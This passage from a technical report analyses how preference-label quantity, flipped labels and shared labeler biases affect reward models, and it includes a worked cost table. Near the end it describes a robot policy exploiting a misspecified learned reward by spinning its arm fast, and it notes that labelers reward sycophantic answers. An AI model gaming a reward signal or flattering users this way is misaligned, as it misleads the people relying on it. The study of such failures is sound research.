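All of these curves use test pairs from the same source as the training pairs. Shen and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench, a public benchmark with chat, reasoning and safety tasks. There, adding data didn't improve results for most datasets on most tasks, and sometimes made them worse. UltraFeedback was best on chat at every size, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, which was nearly four doublings larger but suited the task less well.

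Those models are old and small, and a later experiment used newer, much larger ones. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built 15 million pairs from StackExchange by sampling two answers to a question and treating the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs in a single pass and measured the loss on twelve outside test sets during training.

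On tests where the worse response contains planted errors or goes off topic, the loss kept falling for all three models as data was added. On coding, mathematics and other questions with checkable answers, the result depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion one improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, while the 72-billion one improved throughout. On tests of subjective preference, with labels from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4, more data didn't help any of the models, and on some tests the loss rose.

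The two experiments test different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that larger models gain less. In Shen and colleagues' test, a large model may already know most of what the labels teach about familiar kinds of pair. In WorldPM, the model has to learn from forum votes to judge whether code is correct, and a small model may be unable to do that with any number of votes. Either way, a slope measured on a small model can mislead a developer who plans to train a large one.

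Answer length explains some of the flat results. On validation pairs where the voters preferred the longer answer, WorldPM reached 82% accuracy very early in training and stayed about there. Where they preferred the shorter one, its accuracy started at 57% and improved with the logarithm of the data. A single accuracy curve would average the two and show a modest slope, so plotting different kinds of pairs separately is useful. The large models relied less on length as training went on, which lowered their scores on subjective tests whose labelers liked long answers.

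Wang and colleagues then used their reward models to pick the best of 256 responses. For the 72-billion-parameter model, scores peaked at 0.6 million pairs on Alpaca Eval, a benchmark whose AI judge tends to favor longer responses. Scores on Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to look for concise answers, improved up to 10 million pairs. Scores on three direct tests of the reward model leveled off around 3 million. The amount of data that was enough in this one training run therefore varied by a factor of about 17, depending on the test.

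WorldPM has two features that limit what a buyer of labels can conclude from it. Its curves come from checkpoints within one run, and a checkpoint halfway through isn't always as good as a model fully trained on half the data. The curves also show loss, which can rise when a model becomes overconfident even if its accuracy stays the same. At about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the largest model suddenly dropped, and the team thinks the model had begun to represent preferences in a more general way. The drop occurred in a single run, but extending a straight line through the earlier points would not have predicted it.

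Results from 2026 differ on whether more labels keep helping. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, the best attainable gold reward was still rising slowly at 300,000 comparisons. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge that decides between responses using written criteria, or rubrics, generated for the comparison. The judge's performance leveled off after 3,000 training examples and didn't improve with 20,000. The model that writes the rubrics scored 85.6 after training on 1,000 examples and 86.0 after 12,000. *CDRRM* attributes the plateau to explicit criteria leaving the judge much less to learn from preference labels. If so, a developer who supplies the criteria in words may need far fewer labels, although the test itself could also have caused the plateau.

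### What the new pairs contain

The slope of a learning curve measured by adding random pairs from an existing dataset predicts the value of buying more pairs of the same kind. If a developer spends the money on something else, the returns will follow a different curve.

The cheapest way to get more pairs is often to sample more responses to existing prompts. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared this with adding prompts. They trained reward models on up to 11,000 prompts with 5 to 40 responses each, and tested them by best-of-n on competition mathematics. For the same total amount of data, more prompts worked better than more responses per prompt. Their mathematics labels marked individual responses as right or wrong, so the size of the advantage may differ for preference pairs.

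Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of overlap. If the errors of pairs from the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ pairs with $m$ pairs per prompt are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 10,000 pairs spread over 2,500 prompts are worth 6,250. If they come from rankings of nine responses, with 36 pairs for each prompt, they are worth only 1,250 (own calculation). Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, but the subset procedure can show the effect directly. The developer draws one series of subsets by adding prompts and another by adding pairs to a fixed set of prompts, then compares the two slopes per dollar.

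New prompts may not need to cover new subjects. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and it scored 84.4% on RewardBench with StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Training only on StackExchange's mathematics board still gave 83.3%. If each doubling of the data added one point, Quora would need about fifteen doublings to match StackExchange, which would take more votes than the site could supply (own calculation).

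The responses themselves also matter. Shen and colleagues kept only pairs whose two responses were fairly dissimilar, as measured by a separate embedding model. This often helped their smallest reward model, but the larger ones did no better than with a random sample of the same size. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, all tested on UltraFeedback prompts. Large reward gaps helped explain accuracy, as did connectivity, which concerns how well the training comparisons link to the test responses. A dataset of Reddit answers had the best connectivity, but UltraFeedback still produced the most accurate model because its gaps were much larger.

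Old comparisons become less useful as the policy changes. Meta's team collected new ones from the latest chat model before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it has seen. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses had high scores. As the policy improves, more of its responses score that high.

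A developer can therefore see a flat curve and wrongly conclude that more labels no longer help. If the test pairs come from last year's policy, accuracy on them doesn't measure how much new labels would improve the reward model on this year's responses. Comparing accuracy from month to month can also mislead if the test set changes. Llama 2's helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of the pairs where annotators called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those where the difference was negligible or they were unsure. If better policies produce closer pairs, measured accuracy can fall while the reward model is improving. Reward models trained on different subsets of the labels should all be tested on the same pairs, drawn from the current policy's responses.

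### What the slope says about noise

With the slope in hand, the developer can express a flip rate as a loss of accuracy. Noisy labels with multiplier $M$ do the work of $n/M$ clean ones, which moves the reward model back along its curve by $\log_2 M$ doublings. The loss is

$$b\,\log_2 M$$

The table, calculated for this report, uses the multipliers for evenly matched pairs and three slopes: a nearly flat one, the one for summaries, and one from the middle of the SafeRLHF range. The last slope treats the SafeRLHF percentages as percentage points.

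| Flip rate | Multiplier | 0.2 points per doubling | 1.1 points per doubling | 3.5 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| 40% | 25 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 16.3 |

On the flat curve, even a multiplier of 25 means a loss of less than one point. On the steep curve, a 10% flip rate has the same effect as losing a third of the data, a drop of 2.3 points. Flat curves may be one reason Shen and colleagues' reward models lost little accuracy when the team deliberately flipped some labels.

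The developer can measure the slope with noisy training labels if every subset has the same flip rate, because replacing $n$ with $n/M$ then lowers the whole line by $b\log_2 M$ without changing its slope. Only the test labels need to be clean or have a known error rate.

For random flips, the slope of the curve affects how much better one purchase is than the other, but not which one is better. If the one-dollar labels have 20% flips and the four-dollar specialist labels have none, the same 10,000-dollar budget buys either 10,000 one-dollar labels, equivalent to 3,600 clean ones, or 2,500 specialist labels. The one-dollar labels are therefore the better purchase on any rising curve. Their advantage is 0.6 points on the curve for summaries, 1.8 on the steep one and 0.1 on the flat one (own calculation). On the flat curve, neither purchase is likely to be worth 10,000 dollars.

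This arithmetic is reliable only within the range of sizes the developer has tested. With 40,000 labels and a multiplier of 25, the effective size is 1,600, far below 5,000, the smallest subset in the example. Curves are often steeper at small sizes, so the true loss could be well above the figure in the table. Training on a few much smaller subsets takes little compute and would measure that part of the curve.

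An improvement can also be measured by how much less data it takes to reach the same accuracy. *ResponseRank* (2025) introduces a training method that uses how strongly people prefer a response, and one version measures that strength by the agreement among four annotators. That version matched the ordinary method's final RewardBench score with about 30% fewer pairs. At 1.1 points per doubling, going from 70% of the pairs to all of them adds about 0.6 points (own calculation), and on a flatter curve it would add even less. Each pair also needed four annotations, so the method would need 2.8 times as many labels as the ordinary method with one label per pair.

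## Measuring what wrong labels cost

The data multiplier comes from a large-sample formula. A real reward model, trained for one or two passes on tens of thousands of pairs, may lose either more or less than the formula predicts. A developer can find out which by deliberately corrupting labels in a good dataset and retraining.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Start with the nested subsets from the learning curve, say 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 pairs. Give every pair a random number between 0 and 1. For a flip rate of 20%, swap the chosen and rejected responses wherever the number is below 0.2. Since each pair keeps its number, the 20% version contains all the flips of the 10% version, and the comparison between them is less noisy. Then train a fresh reward model on every combination of size and flip rate, and test all of them on the same untouched pairs. Part of the result might look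 like this (invented figures):

| Added flips | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs | 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 65.1% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| 20% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 65.1% |

With flips, 40,000 pairs give 65.1% accuracy. Without them, 10,000 pairs give the same, so four noisy labels did the work of one clean label. Real results rarely match so neatly, and then the developer divides the drop in accuracy $D$ by the gain per doubling $b$:

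$$M = 2^{D/b}$$

In the table, the flips lower the score by 2.2 points, and doubling the number of labels raises it by 1.1. Making up for the flips therefore takes two doublings, or 4 times as many labels, while the formula for evenly matched pairs gives 2.8 times as many.

A multiplier of 2.8 would have lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, only 0.6 less than the measured drop, which implies a multiplier of 4. If the drop has a standard error of half a point, multipliers from 2.1 to 7.5 fall within two standard errors (own calculation). The range is wide because the multiplier grows exponentially with the drop, so small errors in accuracy become large errors in the multiplier. Repeating the runs with different label flips and random seeds narrows the range.

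If the multiplier is still 4 after several repeats, the dataset may contain many clear pairs, which lose a larger share of their information to flips. Training may also have gone on long enough for the model to memorize individual wrong labels. If the two curves stay parallel, the same multiplier applies at every dataset size. If they converge, flips do less harm in a larger dataset, and the developer should use the multiplier for the size they plan to buy.

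A developer wants to know how much removing existing flips would help, but the experiment measures the harm from adding them. Fitting the formula's exponent to the experiment gives a rough estimate. A multiplier of 4 at 20% flips corresponds to an exponent of 2.7 in $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^k$, rather than 2. Cleaning a dataset with 10% flips would then help as much as having 1.8 times the data, compared with 1.6 times under the original formula (own calculation). This extrapolates toward labels cleaner than any in the experiment, so it's a planning figure at best.

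Four dataset sizes, four flip rates and three seeds make 48 runs, which process as much data as 22.5 runs on the full dataset (own calculation). A developer with less compute can train on clean labels at every size and on noisy labels only at the largest. That still gives a multiplier, but doesn't show whether it changes with dataset size.

### How a model can be robust and the labels mostly wasted

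In 2024, Shen and colleagues tested the effect of flipping labels, using the same four datasets and four models as in their scaling test. They called the datasets "extremely noise invariant" and reported little change in performance until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90%. They varied dataset size and flip rate separately, so the experiment doesn't give a multiplier directly.

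Reporting accuracy as a share of its peak makes a reward model look better than it is, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model peaks at 70%, keeping 95% of that accuracy leaves it at 66.5%, which can fairly be called robust. Keeping 79% leaves it at about 55%, with only about a quarter of its original lead over guessing (own calculation), which is too little to call robust.

On evenly matched pairs, labels with 30% flips have a multiplier of 6.25, so 100,000 such labels carry as much information as 16,000 clean ones. This is consistent with the reward model losing only 3.5 points, because a 6.25-fold difference in dataset size is 2.6 doublings. The loss is therefore 1.3 points per doubling, close to the slopes for summaries and dialogue (own calculation).

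If losing five-sixths of the information lowers the score by 3.5 points, then buying six times as many labels raises it by only about the same amount. This kind of robustness is therefore not an argument for buying cheap labels, although people sometimes take it as one.

The results for the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters don't fit this account. It gained less from each doubling than the smaller models did, so flips should have hurt it less, but they hurt it more. It kept 79% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF and 85% on SafeRLHF, while the 350-million-parameter model kept 89% and 93%. At 1.5 points per doubling, a fall from 70% to 55% would equal about ten doublings, or a multiplier of about 900 (own calculation), which is far more than a loss of information could plausibly explain. A large model can memorize more wrong labels, which may be the reason, or the run may have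 gone badly. The chat version of the same model kept 93% and 91%.

On RewardBench, Shen and colleagues found that flipping labels had no significant effect on the chat and safety tasks until 40% of the labels were wrong. On the harder chat tasks and on reasoning, most of their models were close to guessing before any labels were flipped, so the lack of a visible effect there is not evidence of robustness.

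### Flip experiments from 2026

Results are similar for newer models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped labels in the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and in a dataset of Reddit summaries. They used each reward model to pick the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 judged whether the pick was better than the response model's default answer. The table shows the share of comparisons that the pick won. The last column gives results for a loss function that accounts for flips, and the averages were calculated for this report.

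| Model and data | No added flips | 20% | 40% | 40%, loss that allows for flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, helpfulness | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 71.6% |
| Average | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% | 70.0% |

The dataset size didn't vary, so the results don't show how many points each doubling of the data is worth, which is needed to convert losses into doublings. The ratio between losses can still be checked. On evenly matched pairs, flipping 20% of the labels set a model back by 1.5 doublings, and flipping 40% set it back by 4.6. If every doubling is worth the same number of points, whatever that number is, the loss at 40% should be about 3.2 times the loss at 20%. The average losses are 14.5 points at 40% and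 4.4 at 20%, a ratio of 3.3 (own calculation).

That agreement is closer than we should expect from data this noisy. The four individual ratios range from 2.5 to 6.1, and each win rate, measured on 1,000 test prompts, has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.6 points. The ratio would also be the same for any power of $1-2\varepsilon$, so it supports the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ but doesn't confirm that the factor is squared. Because of the multiplication rule, random flips already in the labels don't invalidate the comparison on evenly matched pairs.

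With 40% of the training labels randomly flipped, the answers the small Qwen model picked for helpfulness lost to the default answer more often than they beat it. Random flips at that rate still leave most labels right, so with enough data they shouldn't make a reward model prefer worse answers. The original labels may already have contained repeated errors on certain kinds of pairs, or the default answers may have been better than a typical sample.

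The loss in the last column is, up to a constant, the likelihood with a built-in flip rate described earlier (own calculation). With 40% of labels flipped, it reduced the average damage from 14.5 points to about 8. The comparison somewhat favors the new loss, because the team chose its assumed flip rate from three settings at each noise level, while the ordinary loss had no flip rate to tune. Even so, the multiplier evidently depends on the training method as well as the labels, so a developer who measures it with one loss function should measure it again after switching to another.

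Some methods try to identify the individual wrong labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison its own weight, which training can lower until the label counts in reverse. They report that this method's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, while ordinary DPO got steadily worse. They also prove a limit on this kind of repair. If someone knows the true rewards and considers a flip as likely as not, their best guess about whether a single label was flipped is wrong 27% of the time when the pair's reward gap is 1, and 2% of the time when the gap is 4. So a method like this can correct flips on clear pairs, but on close pairs a single label doesn't contain enough information.

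In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2, whose annotators record the strength of a preference on seven levels from −3 to +3. They replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels and trained Llama-3.1-8B with a loss that uses preference strength. Because a random draw often falls on the correct side, replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of the preferences and turns another 4% into ties (own calculation). This "25% noise" is therefore much milder than flipping 25% of the labels.

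With 25% of the labels replaced, the average score on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, was 65.5%, against 65.4% with clean labels. On RewardBench, the average fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. The paper's claim that performance at 25% matches the clean baseline therefore holds on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench. With half the labels replaced, the averages were 62.9% on RM-Bench and 75.7% on RewardBench. With three-quarters replaced, they were 59.7% and 72.2%.

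Replaced labels are roughly random, so replacing half of them gives a multiplier of 4, and replacing three-quarters gives 16. The losses then imply a slope of 3 to 4 points per doubling on RewardBench and a little over 1 on RM-Bench (own calculation). This experiment can't test those slopes because every run used the same number of pairs. Individual scores also varied erratically. The RewardBench reasoning score rose from 61.9% to 72.4% when the replaced share went from half to three-quarters, and the additional wrong labels are very unlikely to have caused that increase.

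The same team also tried moving labels up or down by one level. This did almost no harm even when they moved every label: the RewardBench average was 84.6%. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. Errors about how much better a response is seem to do far less harm than errors about which response is better.

### Errors that fall on close pairs

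Uniform flips are easy to produce, but labelers make most of their mistakes on pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, simulated this pattern with a gold reward model that picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $\beta$ is the labeler's reliability. In one series they held the dataset at 40,000 labels and lowered $\beta$ from 10 to 0.5, which raised the error rate from 5% to 38%. In another they fixed $\beta$ at 1 and varied the dataset from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. They scored each reward model by using it to choose the best of 500 responses and measuring the improvement in gold reward.

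The usual Bradley–Terry training did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. As errors increased, its performance fell more than that of a simpler classifier, which learns to predict from each response alone whether it won or lost its comparison. The classifier also improved more consistently as labels were added.

These error rates don't belong in the multiplier formula. If reward gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, a labeler with $\beta = 1$ picks the better response 67.5% of the time. About a third of the labels are "wrong" because of ordinary Bradley–Terry variation, even though none were flipped. Entering that error rate in the formula would give a multiplier of about 8 on evenly matched pairs, when the true figure is 1. Halving $\beta$ raises the error rate from about 33% to 40% and halves the slope of the curve at an even match. Since information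 depends on the square of the slope, the developer needs four times as many labels on such pairs. Raising a random flip rate by the same amount would require about 3.3 times as many (own calculation). The number of labels a developer needs therefore depends on where the errors fall as well as on the error rate.

The difference in quality between the two responses in a pair also matters. When Sun and colleagues built pairs from the two middle-ranked of ten responses, the reward models often failed to improve the gold reward. Pairs of the best and worst responses worked much better. In practice, nobody can select pairs this way without a reward model. Randomly drawn pairs had gaps similar to those in the middle-ranked pairs.

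Wang, Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison with their small Qwen model on helpfulness data. They flipped the labels of close pairs more often while keeping the average flip rate at 20% or 40%. The win rate was 56.8% at the 20% rate, against 55.5% with uniform flips, and 46.0% at the 40% rate, against 43.9%. Those differences are within about two standard errors of a single win rate, so in this case it made little difference which pairs had the errors.

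The appendix to Sun and colleagues' paper combines their two series, testing six levels of reliability at each of four dataset sizes. With two datasets, six response-writing models, three kinds of reward model and five repeats, this makes 4,320 runs (own calculation). The appendix plots the improvement in gold reward, and a reader can get multipliers by measuring the horizontal distance between curves. These multipliers would compare levels of reliability rather than flip rates.

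The paper's 12,000 or so runs were practical because they didn't require retraining a language model each time. A 2-billion-parameter model converted each response into a list of numbers once, and the reward models were small networks or decision trees trained on those numbers. One run takes less than half an hour on a single processor core, and all of them take about 50 hours on a 128-core machine. A developer can use the same shortcut to explore many sizes and flip rates with little compute. But a small network on fixed features may not memorize wrong labels as readily as a full language model, so a few full training runs should confirm the multiplier before it is used to set a budget.

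### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts a pair as correct if the better response gets the higher score, even by a tiny margin. It therefore doesn't measure how much flipped labels have shrunk the reward gaps, which affect a policy trained with a KL penalty.

As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their models' predicted probabilities on RewardBench moved toward 50% while accuracy held up. This happened with fewer flips in models trained on HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena votes than in the others, and the team suggests that HH-RLHF may have had more errors from the start. Wang, Liu and colleagues isolated the effect with a single pair in which one response was always better. Ordinary training settled on an 80% probability that this response was better when 20% of labels were flipped, and 60% when 40% were flipped.

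Calibration can mislead in the opposite direction. Expected calibration error is the average distance between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions come true. When the order of the responses is random, a model that gives every pair a 50% chance has no calibration error, but it is useless for choosing between responses. So although the UltraFeedback model's error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, the drop doesn't show that the model improved.

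The size of the mistakes is more informative. Afsharrad and colleagues trained two models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, one with ordinary Bradley–Terry training and one with their loss for preference strengths. The first ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly and the second 282. On the pairs each model got wrong, the first scored the worse response higher by 3.8 on average, and the second by 0.5. Some of that difference may arise because raw scores can have different scales in different models. Dividing the gaps on wrongly ranked pairs by each model's typical gap would make the comparison fairer. In a flip experiment, these relative gaps would be useful to record alongside accuracy, as would a best-of-n result if a gold reward is available.

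### Wrong labels in the test set

If test labels have random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, a model with true accuracy $A$ appears to have

$$A_{\text{measured}} = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)A$$

If 25% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%. The weaker model is actually 89% as accurate as the stronger one, but it appears to be 93% as accurate (own calculation). Errors in the test labels therefore make reward models look more robust than they are, and any reported share of peak accuracy may be inflated in this way unless the test labels are clean.

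Wrong test labels shrink the drop from added flips and the gain per doubling by the same factor, so the ratio between them, and therefore the multiplier, stays the same. In the example at the start of this section, 25% test errors would turn a drop of 2.2 points into 1.1 and a gain of 1.1 into 0.55, and the multiplier would still be 4. But the differences are half as large while their standard errors stay about the same, so the developer needs four times as many test pairs to reach the same precision. A test that needed 6,000 pairs with clean labels now needs 24,000 (own calculation).

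Anyone who knows the error rate of the test labels can solve the equation for $A$, but the answer is sensitive to that rate. A score of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 90% if a quarter of the test labels are wrong, but 83% if a fifth are (own calculation). It is usually safer to spend part of the labeling budget on several careful votes for each test pair than to correct the score afterwards.

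It's also easy to accidentally add errors to the test set by flipping labels before splitting the data into training and test sets. At a flip rate of 30%, a reward model that is still 70% accurate would then score 58% (own calculation), and the developer would wrongly blame the training labels for the 12-point difference.

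## Checking for errors that more data cannot remove

The flip experiments measure the harm from random errors. Systematic errors, such as a shared preference for longer answers, don't average out as a dataset grows, so a developer has to check for them separately.

### Bias and variance

The squared error in the reward gaps that a model predicts, averaged over pairs, has two parts:

$$\text{squared error} = b^2 + \frac{v}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

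The shared bias $b$ is the typical error that would remain in a predicted gap even with unlimited labels. The variance constant $v$ determines the amount of random error for a given number of clean labels, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. In the simplest case, where training fits $d$ independent weights to evenly matched pairs, $v$ is about $4d$. The example below uses $v = 100$, which corresponds to a very small model with 25 weights (own calculation).

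Suppose a developer can buy either 10,000 expert labels, 10% of them flipped, or 100,000 crowd labels, 25% of them flipped. The expert labels are worth 6,400 clean ones and the crowd labels 25,000. In the table, the crowd labels also have a shared bias of 0.15, and the expert labels have none (own calculation).

| Labels | Random part | Bias part | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 expert | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.0156 |
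| 10,000 crowd | 0.0400 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| 100,000 crowd | 0.0040 | 0.0225 | 0.0265 |
| 1,000,000 crowd | 0.0004 | 0.0225 | 0.0229 |

Without the bias, 100,000 crowd labels would give about a quarter of the experts' squared error. But the bias keeps the crowd's squared error from falling below 0.0225 however many labels are collected, and about 6,900 expert labels would be as accurate as an unlimited number of crowd labels.

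The two purchases are equally good when the length bias is about 0.11, which is small. Before any random flips, labelers with this bias would choose the longer of two equally good responses 52.7% of the time instead of 50%.

The break-even bias grows with the square root of $v$. At $v = 10{,}000$ it is 1.1, which means labelers choose the longer response about 75% of the time (own calculation). A model with a larger $v$ has more random error at the same dataset size, so the crowd's extra labels help it more. A neural network's parameter count would overstate $v$, because pretraining and regularization reduce the random error.

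Training two reward models on separate halves of the crowd labels gives a better estimate. The bias they share cancels, so the average squared difference between their predicted gaps is twice the random error of each model. In the example, this squared difference would be 0.016 with or without the bias, so close agreement between the two models is not evidence that they are right. Comparing a model trained on all the crowd labels with one trained on the expert labels does reveal the bias. Their squared difference would be 0.042, compared with 0.020 from random error alone (own calculation).

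If the experts are also biased, the comparison depends on the difference between the two squared biases. The formula also assumes that training corrects for randomly flipped labels. Ordinary training doesn't, so it shrinks the reward gaps, and more labels don't fix that either.

### Errors that depend on the pair

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a project on how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If random flips caused all the inconsistency, each label would have a 20% chance of being flipped (own calculation). But much of the inconsistency is probably ordinary variation on close pairs, because consistency was low where participants had first called one response only slightly better. The team dropped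 those pairs when testing models. A repeat test also can't detect a stable bias, since it would affect both answers in the same way.

Automatic noise estimates vary widely between datasets. Besides the figures for HelpSteer and HH-RLHF, Pan and colleagues report that Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 47.8% of SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit. If 47.8% were a random flip rate, SHP's 355,000 labels would be worth only about 700 clean ones (own calculation), which is hard to believe. These figures are for whole datasets, so they don't establish that the error rate depends on the pair. The team's own experiments, which flipped labels at fixed rates, don't establish this either.

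Their filtering method can also miss errors that labelers share, because it discards labels that conflict with the labels on similar texts. When labelers make the same mistake on a whole class of responses, the wrong labels agree with one another, so the filter has no basis for removing them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work poorly when the noise resembles a consistent pattern.

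Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated labeling errors whose probability depends on the response pair. They computed each pair's flip probability from the lengths of the two responses, how improbable the text was under a language model, and the difference in reward. They adjusted the rule so that the desired share of the dataset had a flip probability above 0.8, then reversed those labels. The table shows how accurately a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO ranked clean test pairs from HH_Golden, where the better response is usually easy to recognize. The last column shows my own calculation of the accuracy a model would have if it learned the reversed labels as well as the correct ones.

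| Labels reversed | Measured accuracy | If the model learned the reversals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% |

The two columns are close, especially at 40%. With 40% random flips, most labels on every kind of pair would still be right, and the 42,500 training pairs would be about as useful as 1,700 clean ones. On a dataset this easy, that would probably be enough to score well above 59%. But the main results don't include random flips at the same rates, so this comparison is based on the theory. A developer who tested the model on labels with the same reversals would probably have seen high accuracy and noticed nothing wrong.

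Xu and colleagues' method estimates a flip probability for each pair and can treat the label as reversed when the estimate is above one half. It kept accuracy at 98.8% with 40% of labels reversed, although its estimates used only length. This is encouraging for a developer who knows which features correlate with labeling errors. The evidence from real labels is much weaker. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, the method raised accuracy from DPO's 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate of the responses stayed at 67%. Accuracy may have improved because the method gave less weight to ambiguous pairs, so we can't infer from the gain how many of the original labels were wrong.

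### Biases that labelers share

Length is the best-known shared bias, though it is hard to separate from quality because longer answers often do contain more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tries to separate the two directly. The higher-quality output in the original pairs was usually longer, so the team regenerated the lower-quality output to make it the longer one, and returning annotators judged 300 such comparisons. Under the team's assumptions, about 66% of the annotators' original preference for the better output, measured above chance, was associated with length. If annotators had chosen the better output 80% of the time, length would account for 20 of the 30 points above chance. The researchers caution that this may not all be bias.

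The preference for longer responses can vary in size and even reverse. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, both human annotators and GPT-4o favored longer responses when the difference in length was moderate, but the humans tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large. GPT-4o also favored whichever response came second, while the humans had no significant preference for position. The team describes all these preferences as not very pronounced.

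People also prefer responses that agree with them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Many labelers may therefore choose a sycophantic answer, one that tells users what they want to hear, for the same wrong reason.

AI judges have some biases that are weaker or absent in people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested people, reward models and AI judges on pairs of responses that isolated one feature at a time. The models chose the response with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations across all features, and in more than 50% for vagueness and jargon. Replacing people with an AI judge can therefore remove one shared bias but introduce another, and collecting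 more labels from the same judge won't remove the new one.

Removing a known bias is also difficult. According to work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, balancing a dataset by length, or training the reward model to score length separately, weakened the link between reward and length. But both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. Reward models can also favor a particular response format, and correcting for length does not remove that preference (*BA-DPO*, 2026), so an audit needs to cover more than length.

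### When more data made the learned reward worse

In one set of robot simulations, more labels appeared to make the reward model worse, although the formula implies that they should reduce the random error and leave the bias unchanged. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on comparisons between recorded movements, then used reinforcement learning to maximize the learned reward. The robots had to move an arm to a target (Reacher), feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. Because each task has a known true reward, the team could generate labels and check the resulting behavior exactly.

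The experiments used a perfect simulated labeler and four imperfect ones. The first imperfect labeler chose between movements at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The second gave less weight to rewards early in a movement, the third skipped pairs where both movements were poor, and the fourth flipped 10% of labels at random. The reward models trained on noisy labels remained accurate on test pairs, but the robots' behavior got much worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behavior than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

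Tien and colleagues compared datasets of 7,140 and 52,326 pairs, both with labels from the Bradley–Terry labeler, and wrote that adding data under noise "appears to have a negative effect". The share of wrong labels was almost the same, 2.7% in the smaller set and 2.9% in the larger.

I don't think label noise caused this. The labeler's mistakes were random, and in Reacher the true reward also fell when every label was perfect, from −11.9 with 7,140 pairs to −42.7 with 52,326. A robot trained directly on the true reward scored −5.6. In the feeding task, adding more perfectly labeled pairs improved the true reward from −45.4 to −27.4.

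The cause was probably the set of movements in the training data, where faster motion was slightly correlated with higher reward. The reward model learned to reward speed slightly, and reinforcement learning then trained the arm to spin very fast, which scored far higher than reaching the target. The larger dataset also contained less new information than its size suggests. The team formed every possible pair from a set of movements, so increasing the number of pairs from 7,140 to 52,326 required increasing the number of movements from 120 to only 324.

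Noise did seem to worsen this kind of failure. In a robot feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues used EPIC to measure the distance between each learned reward function and the true one. On situations from the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On situations the robot reached during reinforcement learning, the noisy-label reward was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so a test on data like the training data would have favored the worse reward.

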